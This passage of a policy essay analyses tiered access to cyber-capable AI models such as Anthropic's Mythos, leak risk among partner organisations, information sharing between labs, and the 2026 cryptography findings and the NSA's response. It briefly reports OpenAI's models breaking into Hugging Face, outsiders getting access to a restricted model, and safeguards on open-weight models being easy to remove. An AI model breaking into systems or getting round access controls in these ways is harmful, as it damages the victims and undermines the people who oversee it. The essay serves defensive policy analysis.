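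A deeper objection is that private companies are deciding who gets protection. Anthropic's listed grounds for refusal include the laws of the country where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable precautions against another case like Trenchant, but they also mean that Anthropic may turn away an honest security firm in an authoritarian country because of its government, even though the people the firm protects need working hospitals as much as anyone else.

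Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Rejected applicants may apply again after seven days, but the programme's terms mention no independent appeal. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might be the best long-term home for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals and would have no customers to favour.

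Governments already influence who can use these models, and they sometimes restrict access. After the June export restrictions, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that the US government had approved. A foreign hospital or software maker that relies on such a model has to plan for losing it because of a US government decision. Aspen Digital reports that organisations now have to make such plans, and argues that the government should help defenders get models and learn to use them instead of restricting access.

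### Whether a head start is worth having

Uren makes the strongest case that tiers are futile, arguing that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model and that open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove, are catching up. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and therefore wants governments to prepare for anyone being able to run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer.

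Uren is right about routine hacking, as the Ethiopian case shows, but Glasswing was not designed to prevent it. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start, which assumes that others will catch up. Open models have recently been only months behind on hacking tests, so the value of the head start depends on how much defenders can repair in those months.

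Suppose a restricted model finds a set of flaws on the first day, and an open model that can find the same flaws appears later. Each month, defenders fix a constant share of the flaws that are still open. The table shows how many are left when the open model arrives.

| Head start | Left open if defenders fix 2% a month | Left open if defenders fix 15% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94% | 61% |
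| 6 months | 89% | 38% |
| 12 months | 78% | 14% |

At the slower rate, most of the flaws are still open even after a year's head start. A 15% rate closes more flaws in three months than the slower rate does in twelve. A lab that wants its restrictions to matter should therefore put at least as much effort into helping people write and test patches as into keeping its model exclusive.

The 2% monthly rate roughly matches the open-source figures. By early November, seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and a steady 2% a month would have produced 13%. The real rate is higher because many of the reports were recent. Mozilla, by contrast, patched 271 flaws within about two weeks of the announcement, although Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks before that. The head start has probably helped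 a lot with software whose maker is well staffed and much less with software that depends on volunteers.

The calculation leaves out the time users take to install a patch, which can be weeks or years. It also treats every flaw as equally important. If maintainers fix the worst flaws first, a head start is more valuable than the table shows. Aspen Digital makes a similar point about sorting, warning that defenders who receive a model but can't check its findings get "noise without signal".

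These results suggest a narrower version of Uren's conclusion. Tiers can't keep a capability away from criminals for long, and a government would be mistaken to rely on them instead of improving security. But they can still be worthwhile for a few months, because they let the people who maintain the most important software work on it before criminals can.

### How many partners are too many

Each new partner can fix flaws that others would miss, but is also another place where access can leak. The last two columns show the expected total of unauthorised use, assuming that each partner has an independent 1% chance of losing control of its access in a given year and counting overlapping leaks separately.

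| Partners | Chance of a leak in a year, 0.1% each | Chance of a leak in a year, 1% each | Days of unauthorised use, if each leak lasts two weeks | Days of unauthorised use, if each leak lasts one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 7 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | 28 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% | 140 | 10 |

With 1,000 partners at the higher risk, a leak is nearly certain. But because a developer can cut off access, the harm depends heavily on how quickly it notices the leak. If the developer stops each leak within a day, a scheme with 1,000 partners has only slightly more unauthorised use than one with 50 partners where stopping a leak takes two weeks, as it apparently took Anthropic in April. Faster detection would therefore let a lab admit many more defenders for the same overall risk. However, an intruder would keep whatever they had already found, and a skilled one could find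 a good deal in a day.

The number of people with access probably matters more than the number of organisations. If all 200 or so Glasswing members filled their 25 places in the top tier, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access. Halving each member's places would reduce the risk without excluding any organisation, but some security teams would have to share the work among fewer people.

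How much another partner helps depends on what software it maintains. A second company scanning the same open-source library will mostly find the same flaws as the first. A manufacturer of industrial controllers, whose code no other partner can see, may find hundreds of flaws that nobody else could have fixed. A lab should therefore add the manufacturer even if it is somewhat more likely to leak access. A leak also does less harm over time, because stolen access to a model gives an attacker little advantage once anyone can download something equally good. This supports starting with a small group and expanding it steadily, as Anthropic has done.

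Nobody outside the labs can say whether 50, 200 or 10,000 is the right number. They would need to know how many previously unreported serious flaws each group of new partners fixed, how often partners lost control of their access, how long the labs took to notice, and how soon open models could find the same flaws. Anthropic could start by comparing its first 50 partners with the 150 that joined in June. If the later group fixed nearly as many new flaws per member and lost control of its access no more often, the limit was too tight. If it mostly found flaws that others had already reported, the extra access was not worth the risk.

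A lab can also help more organisations without giving them the model. Anthropic accepts applications for products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, and for services in which a security firm's staff use it and hand over only finished work. A hospital that buys such a service can have its security flaws found without holding an account that someone could steal. The security firm holds the access for hundreds of clients, so protecting it matters far more than protecting an ordinary partner.

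## Sharing information between rival labs and with governments

Even a lab that watches its own customers closely may see only part of an attacker's activity. A criminal who loses an account with one lab can open another elsewhere, and the companies accused of distilling American models spread their requests across several services. Labs would catch more of this if they shared what they saw, but they are competitors, and some of what they know would help a rival or an attacker.

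### What labs could share

| Information | Who gains most | What a rival could learn | Could sharing spread capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in other companies' software | The software's maker and users | How good the lab's model is at finding flaws | Yes, until users install a fix |
| Signs of misuse or distillation | Other labs and the attacker's next victims | Who the lab's customers are and how it monitors them | Rarely, unless the report explains the attacker's methods |
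| Breaches of a lab's own security | Labs with the same suppliers | Where the lab is weak | Only if an attacker learns of the weakness before the lab fixes it |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Governments, and defenders who need time to prepare | What a model can do, and perhaps how to train one like it | Somewhat |

A lab that finds a flaw in someone else's software should usually tell only the maker. If it also told five rivals about an unpatched flaw in a web browser, the maker wouldn't fix it any sooner, and five more companies could leak it. The main exception is software the labs themselves run, such as the programs that manage their AI chips. Even then, a lab can often tell its rivals how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw.

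Signs of misuse are more useful to competitors. Suppose an attacker uses the same payment cards and network addresses at five labs, and each lab has an independent 20% chance of noticing in a given month. If any lab that notices warns the others, there is a 67% chance that all five find out that month. A careful attacker would use different cards at each lab, which would make a warning less useful. Sharing also puts honest customers at risk, because one mistaken report could get a security researcher banned from every lab. Each lab should check the evidence itself before acting on it.

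Labs have much less reason to report their own breaches, because doing so could drive away customers. When a hacker read OpenAI's internal forum in early 2023, the company did not tell the FBI. It was more open after its models broke into Hugging Face. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. But Hugging Face had already detected the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Warnings matter most when labs share a supplier. The outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview used information leaked from the contractor Mercor, and any other lab that used Mercor would have wanted to know about the leak immediately.

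Information about capability tests is the hardest to share safely. Rivals who see a high score learn that an ability is achievable and may decide to train for it. The tests themselves are more sensitive than the results, because a lab can train a model on the same kind of simulated network that evaluators use. A reasonable compromise is to give governments the details and publish only a summary.

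Labs can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of such an exchange in August 2025. It covered only publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Testing public models reveals few secrets, but it also gives little early warning because customers and criminals already have access to the models.

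### The Frontier Model Forum

The main arrangement between labs is a voluntary agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in 2025. They agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The Forum's director described the agreement to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*).

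The channel is private, and the testimony gives no examples of its use and no count of the reports members have exchanged, so outsiders can't tell how much it is used. The reports' contents need to stay confidential, but the Forum could safely publish how many reports members sent and how often a report led another member to ban an account.

It is also unclear how much Forum members share reports of distillation with each other. Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would fail without a parallel effort against distillation. The American agencies' September advisory described copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, so somebody had combined evidence about four companies' models. xAI, which makes Grok, is not a Forum member.

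Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models criminals can most easily run without supervision, are not part of the agreement either. They seem unlikely to join soon, since some members accuse them of copying. The agreement can therefore help the six companies protect their own services, but it does little about models that anyone can download.

#### Whether the labs mean the same thing

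A warning about a dangerous capability is useful only if the recipient knows what it means. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds at which members take extra precautions. Most use some version of two tests: whether a model greatly helps people with little hacking skill, and whether it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

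The companies' thresholds differ a lot. Amazon's concerns a moderately skilled attacker, roughly one with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Meta's highest-level concerns include breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish and large-scale fraud. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called "Critical". A model can reach Microsoft's level by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. OpenAI, which rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", requires a model to develop attacks on hardened systems largely by itself, so a model could easily be "Critical" at Microsoft but not at OpenAI.

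The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each company must use its own judgement to interpret words such as "significant" and "meaningful". It also notes that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers. This is a serious gap, because these attackers are the most likely to steal a model and could do the most with it.

Meserole argues that officials would have been less surprised by Mythos if they had followed the trend in AI capabilities. The evidence includes a forecast that the best models would score 87% on a software engineering benchmark in early 2026. Leading models scored about 80% and Mythos scored 93%. But that benchmark doesn't test hacking, and Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. Officials needed better information whether or not the trend predicted Mythos.

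### Channels to governments

Many labs have voluntary arrangements with CAISI, the American testing centre, and the UK's AISI tests models from several of them. Both publish some results and keep others private. CISA is better placed to warn power and water companies, and in January 2025 it published a guide for companies that want to report AI-related incidents.

The NSA's role is the least visible. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article doesn't identify the models or explain what their developers had to change. If the report is accurate, the United States already has a form of model approval, but its rules aren't public.

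When a lab reports a flaw to the government, the choice of agency matters. CISA's job is defence, whereas the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a lab that reports a flaw only to the NSA is relying on it to put defence first.

### What the law allows

Competition law stops rivals from agreeing to set prices or hold back products, but it can allow them to share security information. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. An agreement to delay a new model until defenders were ready would be legally riskier, because competition might have brought the model to customers sooner.

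Export controls also complicate sharing, because telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, and AI labs employ many foreign researchers. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under both sets of rules, and on when the government might have to disclose information they volunteer. A lab may also worry that its report will reveal a trade secret or become evidence in a lawsuit.

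Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address many of these worries. The law protects companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of an attack or ways to defend against one, and exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. It also shields what they give the government from public records requests and lets them share information without losing trade secret protection.

The Act clearly covers software vulnerabilities and the technical traces of an intrusion, but probably not a model's score on a hacking test. Distillation is a harder case because the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A company that copies a model through stolen accounts has done more than violate those terms, but a company that does so through ordinary paid subscriptions may not have.

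The protections have also been unreliable. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few months, then extended it to the end of September 2026. A lab relying on it now has to check whether Congress has renewed it since. Companies are unlikely to build a permanent reporting system around a law that keeps expiring.

### How banks and other rivals share

Banks have shared threat data through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, since 1999. Hospitals, electricity companies and other industries have their own. Members can usually report an attack anonymously, and can limit how widely others share the report. When attackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks used their centre to exchange details.

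There is little good evidence that information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) reduce the number or cost of attacks. Comparing members with non-members would not show whether ISACs help, because companies that join tend to have more security staff already. The best evidence comes from individual successes, such as the court action in which Health-ISAC helped Microsoft and Fortra disrupt criminals' copies of Cobalt Strike.

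Government sharing schemes have had clearer failures. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through CISA's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major contributor stopped sharing them. The Forum has six members and could be just as dependent on one or two companies. The inspector general had earlier found that many shared indicators lacked the context needed to make them useful. Meserole seems to have drawn a similar lesson, urging labs and governments to share fewer, more useful reports.

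Banks are a good guide to how AI labs could share signs of misuse and breaches, but a poor guide to sharing test results. An AI lab's account of how its model found a flaw might help a rival build a better product, whereas one bank's description of a fraud doesn't help another bank do so.

The American government's July 2025 AI plan proposed a separate ISAC for AI. Meserole would rather improve existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster. That would probably work for the Forum's members, but a new centre could do more for the hospitals, utilities and smaller AI companies outside it.

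### The cryptography findings of late 2026

The most important known case of labs sharing a dangerous finding with a government concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. Websites, banks and messaging services mostly rely on two methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, to set up secure connections or prove who they are. Both depend on problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly, though a large quantum computer could. NIST, the American standards agency, has therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements that use different mathematics.

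A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is harder to fix than an ordinary vulnerability, because every system that uses the method has to switch to another. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA warned that adversaries are already doing this, in a notice quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
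|---|---|
| Summer | Labs privately tell the NSA and CAISI that their models are making unexpectedly fast progress |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes attacks on two cryptographic methods |
| October | Anthropic reportedly puts its cryptography research on hold |
| November | Google reportedly brings its own almost to a stop |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes research on post-quantum methods; the press reports a pause at OpenAI |
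| 2 December | The NSA calls for a faster switch to post-quantum methods |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering restrictions on such research |

#### What the labs published and what they withheld

Anthropic published some of its findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview helped researchers seriously weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. They also found a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected systems in use. The research published on 30 November concerned lattices, the type of mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that threatening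 today's systems that way would take a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions".

The findings that worried the government are separate and remain secret. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government, and that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They did not say whether both had found the same weakness. If they had, a third lab could probably find it too, and secrecy would protect against it for less time.

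Early coverage confused the lattice research with the private findings. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's warning to the lattice research. The Financial Times later reported that the private findings had prompted the warning, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure messy and confusing. Nobody had said officially which methods were affected, or whether the findings broke them or only weakened them somewhat.

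In the most specific account of how serious the findings are, VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. This is compatible with the joint statement, because the threat could be serious even if it is not immediate.

#### What the government asked for

The NSA's notice of 2 December told owners of national security systems to list the cryptography they use and speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use approved quantum-resistant methods. An executive order in June had already brought the federal deadline for the switch forward from 2035 to 2030. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

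Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day. Rivals can easily cooperate on this because each benefits when the others' systems are secure and none has to give up a product.

The warning probably gave away part of the secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that websites widely use. From that list, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that the hidden finding might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this and other guesses. Foreign intelligence services can read the same guidance, so a government can hardly tell people what to replace without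 giving attackers some idea of where to look.

#### The reported pause

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Faisal wrote that neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed this. Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused the research at the agency's request (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). VandeHei was unsure whether every lab had complied.

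Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, but they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

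The companies also defended testing models for this ability before release. They may have paused research into new attacks while continuing those tests, which would make the statement consistent with the Reuters report, but they haven't said so. Knowing whether they did would help, because a test that asks a model to break a cipher can produce the same dangerous result as research.

### Whether to slow the research

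Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, thinks researchers should disclose such findings carefully but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that people can trust cryptography only because experts keep trying to break it, and that mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few labs. If American labs stop looking, others may find the same weaknesses first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and could lose business if the public lost confidence in cryptography, but the argument doesn't depend on this interest.

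The timing also favours research. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already replacing its old ones. A weakness in a proposed standard is much easier to fix if it is found before billions of devices use the standard.

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft, since nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been worked out. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the labs' work, according to VandeHei, and neither company can yet claim to keep out a capable state. But a pause doesn't protect the model's weights, and a thief who took them could use the model to do the same research.

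To protect most systems, a pause also has to last until they have switched. The labs expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but the federal deadline is 2030, and many companies and foreign governments will take longer. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests. The lag could be different for cryptography, but it would have to be several times longer for a pause at American labs to give most systems enough time.

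Goldwasser therefore seems right about research in general, but it still makes sense to restrict the few projects closest to a practical attack on a widely used method. A small team with strong security could do that work and tell defenders what it found, while everyone else continued to study proposed standards openly.

### Reporting duties and the government's own interests

All the sharing between labs and the American government in this case was apparently voluntary. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, does require large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days. But it covers stolen model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a lab would not have to report a theft by a spy service that harmed no one. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious security breaches,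 including the theft of weights, within five days.

A duty to report intrusions could discourage labs from looking for them, because labs would only have to report what they find. The CIA failed for a year to notice that someone had taken its hacking tools, and it would not have broken such a rule in that time. Regulators would therefore also need to require monitoring, or send inspectors to check it. They should pass warnings on to rival labs without naming the victim.

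The NSA is considering much tighter control over cryptography. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive research and limit commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers. The agency would also see any significant finding first, according to Faisal. Clearances would make leaks less likely, but they would exclude many foreign researchers, and the limits on commercial users could block the academics who test new standards.

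Seeing a weakness first would also let the NSA use it before anyone fixed it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses and kept them secret. If it did, an earlier warning could have prevented a rushed and expensive migration. There is no public evidence that the agency knew. But Soghoian thinks the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which is supposed to weigh secrecy against public safety, probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

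In this case the government did warn the public, which an agency would not do if it wanted everyone to keep using a weak method. It may have had little choice, because two competing companies knew about the weaknesses and officials could not count on both staying silent. Security clearances would weaken this check, because researchers who hold them can be prosecuted for revealing classified information. As Soghoian understands it, the people who know the details have already had to promise secrecy.

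A better rule would send each finding to the NSA and a civilian agency such as NIST at the same time, and set a date by which they must warn the people who maintain the affected systems. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep such a weakness secret. The labs are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long the government waited before it warned anyone. The labs could publish those dates with little risk once most systems have switched to post-quantum methods.
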